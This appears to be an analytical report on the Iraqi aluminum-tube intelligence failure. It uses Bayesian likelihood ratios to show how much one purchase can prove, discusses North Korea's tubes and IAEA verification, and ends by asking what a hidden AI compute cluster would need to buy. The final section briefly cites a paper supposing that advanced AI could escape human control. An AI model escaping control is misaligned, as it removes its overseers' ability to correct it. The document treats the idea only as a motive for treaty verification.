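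The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee was the agencies' panel for settling such disputes. More than a dozen experts from both sides met there in early August 2002. The panel postponed its second session and never held a third, planned for early September. CIA officials say they were the first to ask for the review, while some DOE officials say the CIA opposed it. One participant said events had overtaken the panel, since the White House was already talking about the tubes in public by September.

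### Public claims before an agreed estimate

On 8 September 2002 the New York Times described the tubes on its front page, citing unnamed officials and mentioning no dispute. That morning Cheney said on television that the tubes were the most alarming evidence that Iraq had resumed its nuclear work, and that he knew "with absolute certainty" that Saddam Hussein was buying equipment to build a nuclear weapon. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, said the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The CIA's own reports had used words such as "suggested" and "could mean".

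The CIA had a chance to correct the claim three days later, when the White House sent it a passage for President Bush that described the tubes as "used in centrifuges". The agency suggested no changes, and Bush used nearly the same words at the United Nations on 12 September.

What Rice knew is disputed. CIA and administration officials said that almost a year before her interview, her staff had heard that DOE's experts doubted the centrifuge theory. Two senior officials said Rice herself knew of a debate before the interview but learned of the rocket explanation only afterwards.

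DOE scientists could not easily argue their case in public. On 13 September an unnamed official told the New York Times that the disagreement was a "footnote, not a split", and the same day DOE told its employees not to discuss the subject with reporters. The department later described this as a reminder to protect secrets. Some of its experts then quietly helped ISIS, Albright's research group, publish the unclassified arguments on 23 September, but few newspapers paid attention.

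### How the estimate dealt with the dissent

That September, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) that they could read before voting on war. Most estimates take months, but the officials in charge had only weeks, so they assembled this one from existing papers. They based the nuclear section largely on recent CIA and DIA assessments, and took the majority view of the tubes from a CIA paper from that month. In that paper, the CIA did mention that "some" in the intelligence community thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets.

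The agencies met on 25 September to agree on the text. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyses satellite images sided with the CIA and DIA. DOE and the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) dissented. According to Albright, about ten agencies had one vote each, so those without centrifuge expertise far outnumbered those with it. DIA represented NGIC, the Army's centre for conventional weapons, which did not attend.

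The estimate called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment programme. DOE agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of that effort. INR went further, believing that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to maintain and acquire nuclear capabilities but that the known activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive programme. The committee coordinating the estimate printed INR's dissent among the key judgments and the longer technical objections in an annex.

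The estimate was also unclear about dates. It said Iraq began rebuilding its nuclear program soon after inspectors left in 1998, and the agencies thought Iraq needed five to seven years to build a weapon, yet the estimate predicted one between 2007 and 2009. The senior intelligence officer for nuclear matters told Senate staff that the five to seven years were counted from 2002.

Senators received the document on 2 October and voted 77 to 23 on 11 October to authorise war. Some senators had relied on briefings rather than reading it, and the public version said only that "some" analysts thought the tubes were probably for conventional arms. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, told Barstow and colleagues that he voted against the resolution partly because he doubted the claims about the tubes.

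### The inspectors' answer

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq late that year, and their findings at the Nasser factory supported the rocket explanation. On 22 January 2003 Joe flew to Vienna to argue his case again. One participant said the IAEA's experts were "embarrassed and disgusted".

On 27 January the IAEA told the Security Council that the tubes appeared consistent with Iraq's explanation and would not suit centrifuges unless Iraq modified them. The next evening Bush told Congress that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "suitable for nuclear weapons production". An official who helped check the speech said the White House thought the IAEA had examined only Iraq's old tubes. Officials in Vienna and Washington said the agency's analysis had covered the new tubes too.

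Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, made the fullest public case that the tubes were for centrifuges on 5 February. He told the Security Council that experts disagreed, but also that the tubes' tolerances far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets. INR, his own intelligence bureau, had warned him two days earlier that the American Mark 66 rocket used the same alloy and similar tolerances. He did drop a proposed line claiming the tubes were so precise that rolling one under his hand would deform it.

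On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion began, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei reported that extensive investigation had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets.

### Why the rocket explanation never got a proper test

NGIC's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser-81, a rocket Iraq had been making for years. They told the presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman that they had no access to the IAEA's information and had not received DOE's papers. One learned of DOE's position only from the CIA and DIA, both of which rejected it. The commission's *Case Study* argues that the analysts should have looked harder, especially because the IAEA had listed the rocket in its catalogues of Iraqi weapons.

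NGIC's mistake did a lot of damage because it was the recognised authority on such weapons. Its opinion made CIA analysts more confident, the CIA's outside contractors cited it, and the estimate quoted it in support of the majority view. These judgments, which a reader might have thought independent, all relied on a comparison that left out the Nasser-81, the rocket the tubes were for. The text box that quoted NGIC also mentioned that inspectors had found tubes of "apparently similar dimensions" and that Iraq had said they were for the Nasser-81.

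NGIC later defended its comparison with a chart showing the Iraqi tubes alongside two American rockets. DOE objected that the chart omitted 25 pages of tolerances for one of the rockets, the Mark 66, and that these showed the American tubes were more precise.

The CIA could also have found the match by obtaining the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. One of its officers suggested this, but in early September 2002 the agency turned the idea down because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. WINPAC's centrifuge analyst told Senate staff that he had tried twice to get information from the foreign government concerned and received none. Both accounts may be true, but neither the CIA nor DIA obtained the drawings until well after the war started.

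The CIA asked for outside opinions but controlled what the reviewers saw. On 16 September 2002 it gave a group of contractors intelligence reports and analysis, including NGIC's. Their paper, delivered the next day, concluded that the tubes were consistent with centrifuges and seemed inconsistent with rockets. The contractors had not discussed the data with any other agency. DOE analysts told Senate staff that the contractors judged Iraq's pressure tests too severe for rockets because nobody had given them data on the pressure inside rocket motors.

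National Review quotes a passage, apparently from the memoir of George Tenet, then CIA director, that describes a "red team" of highly experienced Oak Ridge experts whom the agency brought in to test its theory. If Tenet meant these contractors, they were experienced, but they had little chance to challenge the theory in a single day with only one side's papers. The CIA's spin tests had a similar weakness because the agency ran them without consulting DOE. Asked why, the WINPAC analyst told Senate staff that the agency had paid for the tests and was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". His superiors say the committee took his words out of context.

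Most of the CIA's papers on the tubes went only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not correct them. The CIA said it had written them for the president, to answer policymakers' questions, or on very narrow subjects. DOE, by contrast, published its May 2001 finding on a classified network that other agencies and the White House could read. Tenet said he did not know of the dispute until mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began.

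The White House had some knowledge of the disagreement. CIA officials say they repeatedly described it in briefings for National Security Council staff, and a senior administration official confirmed that he knew of differing views by late 2001. But the CIA's oral summaries were a poor substitute for DOE's own argument.

Analysts who did hear the rocket explanation had a reason to dismiss it. The CIA told officials it was probably a "cover story" and suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports about the agencies' disagreement. NGIC reasoned that Iraq had invented the story because it knew the tubes' real purpose had been discovered. But Iraq had declared the rocket in 1996, several years before it ordered these tubes. The commission objected that, by this reasoning, no evidence could have disproved the centrifuge theory.

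In a closed session, one CIA official cautioned members of Congress against discussing the rocket explanation in public because he feared that the Iraqis would adopt it once they heard it. His advice also kept the best argument against the administration's claim out of the public debate.

### Magnets, scientists and uranium from Niger

Besides the tubes, most agencies relied on other signs of a revived programme, which the estimate listed. The Senate committee and the commission later reviewed the reports behind each one.

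| Claim in the estimate | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein took a personal interest in the tubes | One report from a foreign service; two CIA officers at the meeting remembered the exchange differently |
| Many workers for a new magnet factory came from the old centrifuge programme | They came from the electromagnetic programme, and probably worked there because they knew about magnets |
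| A company seeking tubes also sought balancing machines | The estimate confused two companies that were looking for different machines |
| Iraq's atomic energy commission was expanding its laboratories, factories and buying networks | One report of a new office building and a planned polytechnic school |
| Many nuclear scientists had recently moved back to the commission | The CIA could find no report of this; some staff changes followed an order to replace government managers after five years |
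| Saddam Hussein told the commission that its responsibilities had doubled | He said so in a speech praising work on medicines |
| Activity at suspect nuclear sites pointed to a revival | Scientists had gathered there before 1998, and the CIA knew of no new activity |

Some reports suggested otherwise. In September 2001 a commission employee complained that the nuclear programme had been stalled since the Gulf War. Another report said that most of the key nuclear scientists had retired, died or left Iraq by late 1999.

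The estimate mentioned uranium from Niger in its text but did not list it among its reasons. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a deal to send Iraq uranium concentrate (yellowcake). One described an agreement for 500 tons. In February 2002, the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract, though he thought an Iraqi delegation had wanted to raise the subject in 1999.

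In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the supposed deal. INR soon warned that they might not be authentic, but WINPAC did not obtain copies for several months. The IAEA recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it received them. They contained false signatures and the wrong titles for officials, and one referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday. The CIA withdrew the original reports in April 2003, after the invasion.

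### How DOE came to be half right

DOE's analysts were right about the tubes, but the department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It pointed to the magnets and balancing machines, the scientists, the activity at suspect sites and the Niger reports. Yet it conceded that it had no evidence the magnets were for a nuclear programme, and no other agency gave those reports much weight. The commission called this "a flawed analytical position".

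Inexperience may be part of the explanation. Thomas Ryder, who represented the department at the September meetings, had been acting head of its intelligence office for only five months. Intelligence officials at the meetings said he relied largely on the Niger reports. Several of the department's scientists told Barstow and colleagues that his stance stunned them because they saw no compelling evidence of a revived programme.

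Politics may also explain part of the misreading. A former senior intelligence officer told the commission that DOE's position had "made sense politically but not substantively". The DOE analyst at the meetings said nobody had pressed the department to agree, but he conceded that DOE "didn't want to come out before the war and say" Iraq was not rebuilding.

The agencies' agreement was therefore poorly supported. The CIA's case depended mainly on the tubes, which DOE thought were for rockets. DOE relied in part on the Niger reports, which the CIA had not used in its own case. A senator who read only the headline judgment would have learned that every agency but one believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but not that the CIA and DOE each relied on evidence the other doubted.

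### Bad analysis, political pressure or a reasonable mistake?

In July 2004, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed the analysts. It concluded that the available information had pointed to rockets and that the intelligence did not support the judgment about a revived nuclear programme, and it criticised the CIA for keeping useful expertise out of the debate. Drawing on the committee's findings, Levi (2004) argues in *Technical Difficulties* that most critics had overlooked a simpler cause, technical incompetence. The estimate had compared the tubes with two different centrifuges, which he likens to deciding that something six feet tall and weighing 50 pounds must be human because some humans are that tall and others are that light.

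The commission, which reported in March 2005, thought that analysts' reasonable suspicion of Iraq had grown so strong that they in effect demanded proof that it had no programme. It found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the assessments, and every analyst it asked denied having changed a judgment because of such pressure.

Neither inquiry covered the whole question. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence they received. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence postponed its study of officials' public statements to a second phase, and the White House refused to give it the president's daily briefs. In its *Statement on Intelligence Report* (2004), the Carnegie Endowment complained that the Senate report told "less than half the story". The committee later filled some of the gap. Its *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and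 Links to Terrorism* (2006) compared the estimates with what investigators had found in Iraq. In June 2008 the committee concluded that officials' statements about a nuclear programme had generally matched the intelligence estimates but had not conveyed how much the agencies disagreed.

The original mistake is hard to attribute to the campaign for war, because the CIA reached its view in April 2001, five months before the 11 September attacks and more than a year before the White House began its public case against Iraq. Political pressure more plausibly affected the agencies' judgments in the autumn of 2002. Albright points out that the agencies seem to have voted on the tubes after senior officials had already declared what they were for, so some may have voted with the administration. The rush to finish the estimate also left no time for the expert panel to resolve the dispute.

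Ellen Laipson, a former vice chair of the National Intelligence Council, argues in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that the commission asked about pressure too narrowly. Analysts can truthfully say that nobody made them change a sentence even when they work for officials who openly disdain views they dislike. Analysts are also rewarded for pleasing policymakers, and their profession sees its main job as warning of danger, so few supervisors discourage them from assuming the worst. Her account of the atmosphere is persuasive, but it is not evidence that the atmosphere changed any particular judgment.

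The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the case in detail, thought the official inquiries were too harsh. He argued that active weapons programmes were the most reasonable inference from Saddam Hussein's record, and that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have reversed their conclusion. INR's position supports this view. Although it was the most sceptical agency in the estimate, it still believed that Iraq was making a limited effort to acquire nuclear capabilities.

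His argument works less well for the tubes themselves, because analysts could find out the size of Iraq's rockets, whereas they had to guess at Saddam Hussein's intentions. The commission called the question largely technical, with the critical facts "known or knowable", and DOE had published them in 2001. The CIA's analysts eventually accepted that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but as of March 2005 the agency had not published a reassessment.

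## How much can one purchase prove?

One purchase proves little unless innocent buyers rarely make it. Most US agencies asked whether Iraq's aluminum tubes would work in a centrifuge. A more useful question was how much more likely a centrifuge builder was to place that order than a rocket factory. Bayes' rule converts that ratio into a change in the odds that the tubes were meant for centrifuges.

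### Odds and likelihood ratios

If an analyst thinks a buyer is three times as likely to be making rockets as centrifuges, the odds of centrifuges are 1 to 3. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a new piece of evidence:

revised odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the rival explanation. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick illustrated the rule for his CIA colleagues with two boxes of poker chips, one 60 per cent red and the other 40 per cent red, with the rest blue. The probability of drawing a red chip from an unknown box is 0.6 if it is the mostly red box and 0.4 if it is the other, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each blue chip divides them by 1.5. After 12 red chips and 8 blue, even odds become about 5 to 1 in favour of the mostly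 red box.

Suppose that a small engineering firm orders a high-speed balancing machine, and that 90 per cent of firms working for a centrifuge programme would order one in a given year, against 3 per cent of ordinary firms. (These figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.03, or 30, so the order multiplies the odds that the firm works for a centrifuge programme by 30. But suppose the base rate, meaning the share of such firms that work for a programme before we consider the order, is only one in a thousand. The starting odds are then 1 to 999 and the revised odds are 30 to 999, a probability of about 3 per cent. An official who investigated every such order would visit about 33 innocent firms for each guilty one.

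The ratio also depends on the rival explanation. A missile factory might need the same balancing machine as much as a centrifuge workshop does, so the order barely changes the odds between the two.

### Which evidence separates the explanations?

Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based on articles he wrote for CIA analysts, describes a similar test that needs no arithmetic. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he tells analysts to draw a table with every reasonable explanation across the top and the evidence down the side, then work along each row, asking how well that piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence is diagnostic if it fits some explanations much better than others. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it is not very diagnostic of which illness, because so many illnesses cause it.

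Heuer also advises analysts to try to disprove explanations instead of confirming them, since anyone can list many facts that fit a favourite theory. He suggests they ask what they would expect to see if an explanation were true, and whether they have seen it.

All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be made into rotors, but this does little to show whether the tubes were meant for centrifuges or rockets. A strong, light tube made for a rocket could often be made into some kind of rotor too.

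### Scoring the tubes

The ratios in this table are illustrations, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the product. Each ratio is the probability of the feature if the tubes were for centrifuges, divided by its probability if they were for rockets, so a ratio below one favours rockets.

| Feature of the order | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7075-T6 aluminum | 1 | Strong enough for rotors, and common in rockets |
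| Price | 1 | Close to an ordinary American quote |
| Secrecy and a false end use | 1 | Sanctions gave Iraq reason to hide either purpose |
| Tight tolerances | 2 | Tighter than a rocket needs, but looser than a rotor needs |
| Anodized surface | 1/4 | Standard practice for missiles, a complication for centrifuges |
| Same dimensions as a rocket that Iraq had declared | 1/10 | Expected for rockets, a coincidence or a disguise for centrifuges |
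| No known orders for the other centrifuge parts | 1/2 | Expected for rockets, but the agencies could have missed them |

Multiplied together, the ratios come to 1/40. The evidence as a whole is 40 times as probable if the tubes were for rockets.

Some of these scores are generous to the CIA. The Department of Energy judged in September 2002 that Iraq was buying the tubes with about the same security as its ordinary military goods, and less than the department would expect for a weapon of mass destruction, so it would have scored secrecy below one. The tolerances get a 2 because rocket engineers found them the hardest feature to explain. The chance that a centrifuge designer would independently choose the rocket's inner diameter, outer diameter and wall thickness is probably far below one in ten. The dimensions get 1/10 rather than a lower score mostly to allow for the possibility that Iraq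 copied the rocket tube on purpose.

How far this evidence should move an analyst depends on where the analyst started:

| Starting odds of centrifuges | Odds after the evidence | Probability of centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 10 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Even | 1 to 40 | 2% |
| 1 to 10 | 1 to 400 | 0.2% |

An analyst who was almost certain at the start that the tubes were for centrifuges would still believe it after weighing the evidence correctly. The mistake would be in the starting odds. Many analysts were confident that Iraq wanted a bomb, but that did not justify equal confidence that a given order of tubes was for one. Iraq had made rockets from such tubes for years and had never built a centrifuge with rotors of this size. Given that record, even an analyst who believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme should have started at even odds or lower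 that the tubes were for centrifuges.

Small errors in the ratios also compound quickly. If an analyst judges that the alloy, the price, the secrecy and the tolerances each double the odds of centrifuges, together they multiply the odds by 16 and turn an even chance into 94 per cent. Leaving out evidence can do as much damage. The Army's rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, and without that row the table's ratios multiply to only 1/4. An analyst who began at 10 to 1 for centrifuges would then still favour them by 2.5 to 1.

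### Why a cover story cannot count as evidence

The CIA and the Army's analysts dismissed Iraq's rocket explanation as a cover story, reasoning that the *Case Study* criticised. Bayes' rule shows exactly what was wrong with it. The likelihood ratio for Iraq's statement is:

probability that Iraq says "rockets" if the tubes are for centrifuges ÷ probability that Iraq says "rockets" if they are for rockets

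If Iraq wanted the tubes for rockets, it would almost certainly say so when inspectors asked, so the bottom number of the ratio is close to one. The top number, the probability that a centrifuge builder would say the same, cannot be noticeably larger because no probability exceeds one. If a centrifuge builder would always claim the tubes were for rockets, the ratio is about one and the odds barely change. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the builder would tell another story or refuse to answer, the ratio is about 0.7 and the odds of centrifuges fall. The statement could raise those odds only if an honest rocket maker were less likely than a liar to mention rockets.

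That is not impossible, because sanctions gave Iraq a reason to hide rocket purchases too, and its middleman had told the exporter that the tubes were for car parts. But Iraq had little reason to hide the rocket from inspectors, because it had declared it to the UN in 1996.

Whatever the tubes were for, the probabilities of all the answers Iraq could give must add up to one, so if one answer raises the odds of centrifuges, some other answer must lower them. An analyst who takes "they are for rockets" as evidence of centrifuges should be able to name an answer that would have been evidence against centrifuges. An admission that the tubes were for centrifuges would almost certainly not be that answer.

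Deception can still be the right explanation. Heuer warns analysts not to reject it just because they have seen no sign of it, since a well-planned deception leaves few signs. Analysts can take it seriously by treating "centrifuges disguised as a rocket order" as a separate explanation. It fits the evidence nearly as well as real rockets do, but it is only one of the ways to buy centrifuge parts, so it gets only part of the starting probability of a centrifuge program. If an analyst begins at even odds between centrifuges and rockets, and thinks that one centrifuge builder in ten would copy a declared rocket tube, the disguise starts at 1 to 10 against real rockets. Further signs of rockets will leave those odds roughly unchanged.

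### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. In general, the ratio for two pieces together is the ratio for the first times the ratio for the second once the analyst knows the first. If a report only repeats an earlier one, its ratio is one.

The table above breaks this rule. If Iraq had copied the rocket tube as a disguise, it would probably have asked for the rocket makers' coating too. Once an analyst has allowed for a disguise in the row on dimensions, the anodizing should count for little or nothing. The combined ratio is then closer to 1/10 than to 1/40. An analyst who started at even odds would end at 9 per cent instead of 2, and one who started at 10 to 1 would end near even odds. Rockets remain the more likely explanation, but by a smaller margin.

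The agencies made a similar mistake in the other direction. The CIA and its contractors relied partly on the Army's view that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets, so the three opinions were not independent. A reader who gives each opinion a likelihood ratio of 3 gets a combined ratio of 27, but the second and third should have added much less.

Zlotnick's rule was to score events, not reports, and to merge items so closely linked that scoring them separately would count the same evidence twice. Several reports of one event can make an analyst surer that it happened, but they do not make the event more diagnostic. For doubtful reports, he suggested raising the likelihood ratio to the power of the report's reliability. A ratio of 1.5 from a source who is right half the time then becomes about 1.2. He warned that the reliability rating must come from the source's record, not from whether the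 analyst likes what the source reported.

### The other parts of the machine

Checking for complementary purchases is often a better test than examining the first item more closely. A buyer may want strong tubes for many reasons, but few projects other than a centrifuge plant need tubes, end caps, bearings and vacuum pumps in matching numbers.

Seeing no such orders proves more when intelligence agencies would be likely to notice them. If they would notice such orders nine times in ten, seeing none has a ratio of about 1/10. If they would notice half, the ratio is 1/2, and if they would notice none, it is 1 and seeing none proves nothing. The table uses 1/2 because Western governments had caught some of Iraq's centrifuge orders before 1991 but apparently none of its orders for electromagnetic enrichment.

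The magnets, balancing machines and machine tools in the National Intelligence Estimate did little to show whether Iraq wanted the aluminum tubes for centrifuges or rockets. They looked like complementary purchases for a centrifuge program, but a country making rockets and missiles could want all of them along with the tubes.

### An order that did serve centrifuges

In June 2002, while US agencies were arguing about Iraq, a metal dealer in Singapore invoiced A.Q. Khan's network for tubes made of 7075 aluminum, the alloy Iraq had ordered. The customer was Urs Tinner at SCOPE, the Malaysian factory that made parts for Libya. ISIS's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) reproduces the invoice, one of hundreds of documents the group obtained in 2004. The tubes were preforms, partly machined pieces that a computer-controlled tool cuts to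 their final shape. Another Malaysian company near SCOPE made them into centrifuge rotors for the P1, Khan's older model.

If the same alloy went into rockets in Iraq and rotors in Malaysia, an analyst can learn little about a tube's purpose from its alloy. Strict quality demands don't help much either. SCOPE complained about flawed tubes, and the dealer asked its own supplier for a discount because about 20 per cent of the deliveries were poor, but Iraq's rocket engineers were just as demanding.

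The rest of the invoice was far more revealing because it listed preforms for several parts of the newer P2 centrifuge, a set of shapes that a rocket factory would have had little reason to order. Somebody with drawings of the P2 could have reached a likelihood ratio in the hundreds in favor of centrifuges from the invoice alone. Without the drawings, it would have looked like a list of aluminum pieces ordered by an engineering company. ISIS uses the documents to show how easily the network bought its metal, although such 7075 tubes are on export control lists and usually need a licence.

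### The tubes for North Korea

North Korea's tubes fitted a known centrifuge much better than Iraq's did, but analysts still drew wrong conclusions from them about what North Korea had built. In early April 2003, workers in Hamburg loaded 22 tonnes of aluminum tubes onto a French ship just as the German government vetoed the export, according to a Spiegel report described in The Irish Times' *German held over suspect nuclear link with N Korea*. Authorities stopped the cargo on its way. DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003) covers the prosecution that October of the head of the German company Optronic over 214 tubes that prosecutors said were for North Korea.

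Other tubes had already reached North Korea, which imported 150 tons of them from Russia in June 2002, according to *N. Korea Offers Evidence to Rebut Uranium Claims* (Kessler, 2007). In July 2002 US intelligence concluded that North Korea was building a large enrichment plant that would be fully operational by 2005. Washington accused North Korea of violating a 1994 agreement that had frozen its plutonium reactor. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and restarted the reactor.

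US confidence in the enrichment plant fell over the next few years. According to reporting quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007), the CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea was constructing a plant, but its later reports mentioned only a "goal" of doing so, and then nothing. In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the chief US intelligence officer for North Korea, told Congress that there was high confidence that the country had acquired materials for a large programme but only "mid-confidence" that the programme existed.

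That month Albright (2007), in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, argued that the 2002 estimate rested mainly on the tubes. He agreed that they were consistent with the outer casing of a P2-type centrifuge, and that North Korea had a small programme with a starter kit from Khan. But the tubes were made of a common type of aluminum. King's College London's *Nicholas Kaiga and transhipment of aluminium tubes* notes that one such alloy, 6061, is not controlled because it is unsuitable for rotors. Nobody had seen large orders for the more sensitive parts, which Albright thought North Korea would have had to seek abroad. He suggested that North Korea might have stored the tubes, bought them for another country, or planned a plant that it never finished. He also thought the agencies' errors over Iraq were a reason to distrust their assessments of North Korea from the same period.

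In late 2007 North Korea gave the United States a sample of the tubing to show that it had been used for conventional purposes. Kessler reported in *Uranium found on North Korean tubes* that US scientists found traces of enriched uranium on the sample. The uranium might have come from a North Korean enrichment plant or from the Pakistani centrifuges that North Korea already had. The traces were strong evidence against an innocent explanation but weak evidence of a large plant, since a few dozen machines could also have left them.

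On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker and two colleagues into a building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker 2010) describes his surprise at finding what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges, when he had expected a few small groups. The casings looked like aluminum, and an engineer told him the rotors were made of alloys containing iron, which suggested a P2-type machine. The building had been a fuel rod factory when Hecker visited it in February 2008, and no foreign observers had noticed its conversion. His later article, *What I Found in North Korea*, concludes that the North Koreans had most likely built and run the machines elsewhere for years before moving them.

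The tubes were therefore good evidence that North Korea wanted many centrifuges, but poor evidence that a large plant would be running by 2005. A country that would finish in 2010 was about as likely to order tubes in 2002 as one that would finish in 2005. Heinonen (2020), in *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity*, estimates that even without major obstacles, North Korea could not have had a demonstration plant before 2005. Albright was right to question the timetable, but he seems to have underestimated the programme.

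His argument from missing purchases turned out to be the weak point. Heinonen cites Albright's own later analysis, which found that the purchases of 2002 and 2003 could have supplied enough material for 8,000 to 12,000 P2-type centrifuges. It still found no evidence that North Korea had bought maraging steel, which the rotors of such machines need. North Korea had evidently got rotors anyway, so it may have bought the steel unnoticed or used a weaker material. The missing end caps in Iraq correctly pointed away from centrifuges, but the missing steel in North Korea misled the agencies because they saw too little of its trade.

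### Guesses, costs and careful buyers

Probabilities such as the chance that a centrifuge builder would anodize a tube are guesses, and two honest experts may give very different ones. Writing them down still helps, because colleagues can then see which rows they disagree about and what information would settle the matter, such as the rocket drawings in the case of Iraq's tubes.

People also draw conclusions that don't match their own numbers. Zlotnick describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which students judged how strongly a series of reports pointed to war. Their ratios for the individual reports implied odds of 19 to 1, but their overall judgment was typically about 2 to 1. The students were too cautious, while the CIA's analysts were too confident about the tubes. This may be because the students were given their evidence and did not have to judge its reliability, whereas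 the analysts started with ratios that were too high and counted some evidence more than once.

A government deciding whether to act on a suspicion needs to weigh the harm from each possible mistake as well as the odds. It makes sense to act when the odds of a secret programme are higher than the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from missing the programme. A needless inspection does very little harm compared with an undetected bomb, so odds of 1 to 40 can justify sending inspectors to a rocket factory, but they fall far short of justifying a war. False alarms can also do more harm than they first appear to. In North Korea, US accusations about an uncertain uranium programme led to the collapse of a working freeze on plutonium, and by 2007 experts thought the country had enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons.

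A careful buyer who knows which purchases look suspicious will also prefer ones that innocent firms make, which pushes the likelihood ratios towards one. Ratios based on buyers caught in the past will therefore overstate how easy it will be to catch the next one. Heuer suggests marking each piece of evidence by how easily somebody could hide or fake it. A false end-use statement is easy to write, but a centrifuge programme cannot do without rotors, so evidence about rotors is harder to manipulate.

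### Attempts to make the method official

In 1967 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence tested Bayes' rule on the Cuban missile crisis. Analysts reviewed the evidence from 1962, starting with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. By mid-September the odds had narrowed to 3 to 1 against, which agreed with the estimate published at the time, and by the end of the first week of October they were even. American aircraft photographed the missiles about a week later. The result is encouraging, but the analysts weighing the evidence in 1967 knew how the crisis had ended.

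Zlotnick also criticised the method because the starting odds can largely decide the result when analysts have few separate pieces of evidence. This was the situation during the Cuban military build-up, when the United States collected a great deal of intelligence on comparatively few subjects, leaving little separate evidence once analysts had merged related reports. He suggested that analysts might do better to report how far the evidence had moved the odds. For the tubes, they would have told officials that the evidence favoured rockets by a factor of between 10 and 40, and let them supply their own starting odds. CIA's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* recounts that the agency used Bayesian analysis again in the 1970s, for instance on the chance of a North Vietnamese offensive in 1974.

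The IAEA makes a related judgment about whole countries. In what it calls state evaluation, the agency compares a government's declarations with the agency's inspection results and other information, such as news reports and tips from other governments. Krawec attributes the system's reliability to this cross-checking. Cross-checking works best when the sources are independent, but a news report and a government's tip may come from the same official. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes tips from intelligence agencies as irreplaceable for finding secret sites.

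The IAEA's most favourable finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. NTI defines the standard as "sufficiently high confidence" that the country's declarations are correct and complete, without a numerical threshold. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that for 2024 the IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries that had accepted its wider inspection powers and was still evaluating 61.

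Some researchers want to put numbers on the search for secret plants, partly so that the agency can justify how it divides its budget between declared and undeclared sites. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, compare four ways of estimating the chance that inspectors would miss one:

- Assume that the search for secret plants works as well as inspections of declared ones, which miss about 10 per cent of violations when every measure is in place. This is simple, but nobody can check it.
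- Use Bayes' rule, taking the probability of each sign from the IAEA's list of indicators for each nuclear process.
- Count past successes and failures. There have been few violations to count, and the ones that nobody has discovered are missing from the total.
- Estimate the errors at each stage of the agency's work, from planning and collection to the final report, and combine them. Somebody still has to estimate the error at each stage.

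Bayes' rule applies most directly to purchases, but Listner and colleagues could not say where the starting odds should come from. To avoid discrimination, the IAEA would have to give every country the same odds, which they concede would hardly be realistic. Giving Iraq and Iceland the same odds, for example, would ignore Iraq's record.

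## What would a hidden AI computing cluster have to buy, and how distinctive is each item?

A hidden AI cluster, meaning a large set of AI chips linked to train or run AI models, would need chips, networking, cooling and electricity. Only the chips are a clear sign of AI work. Hospitals, factories and cryptocurrency mines also buy much of the other equipment, just as rocket factories and centrifuge builders both bought strong aluminum. Outsiders can link most of the world's AI chips to an owner, but they have located only about half of the computing capacity. Smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China.

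### Why anyone would look

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that rival states may need to limit advanced AI together if it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build or escapes human control. No such agreement exists yet. A state that held back alone could fall behind, so each would want to check that the others were keeping to the rules. Besides inspecting declared data centres, governments would need assurance that nobody had a secret data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, outside the agreement.

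Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking compliance, with satellite images and open-source information as weaker supplements. Three of the six use security features inside the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and the others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Intelligence agencies would do most of the monitoring of purchases. A state could do this without the other side's permission, but third parties would find it hard to check the results.

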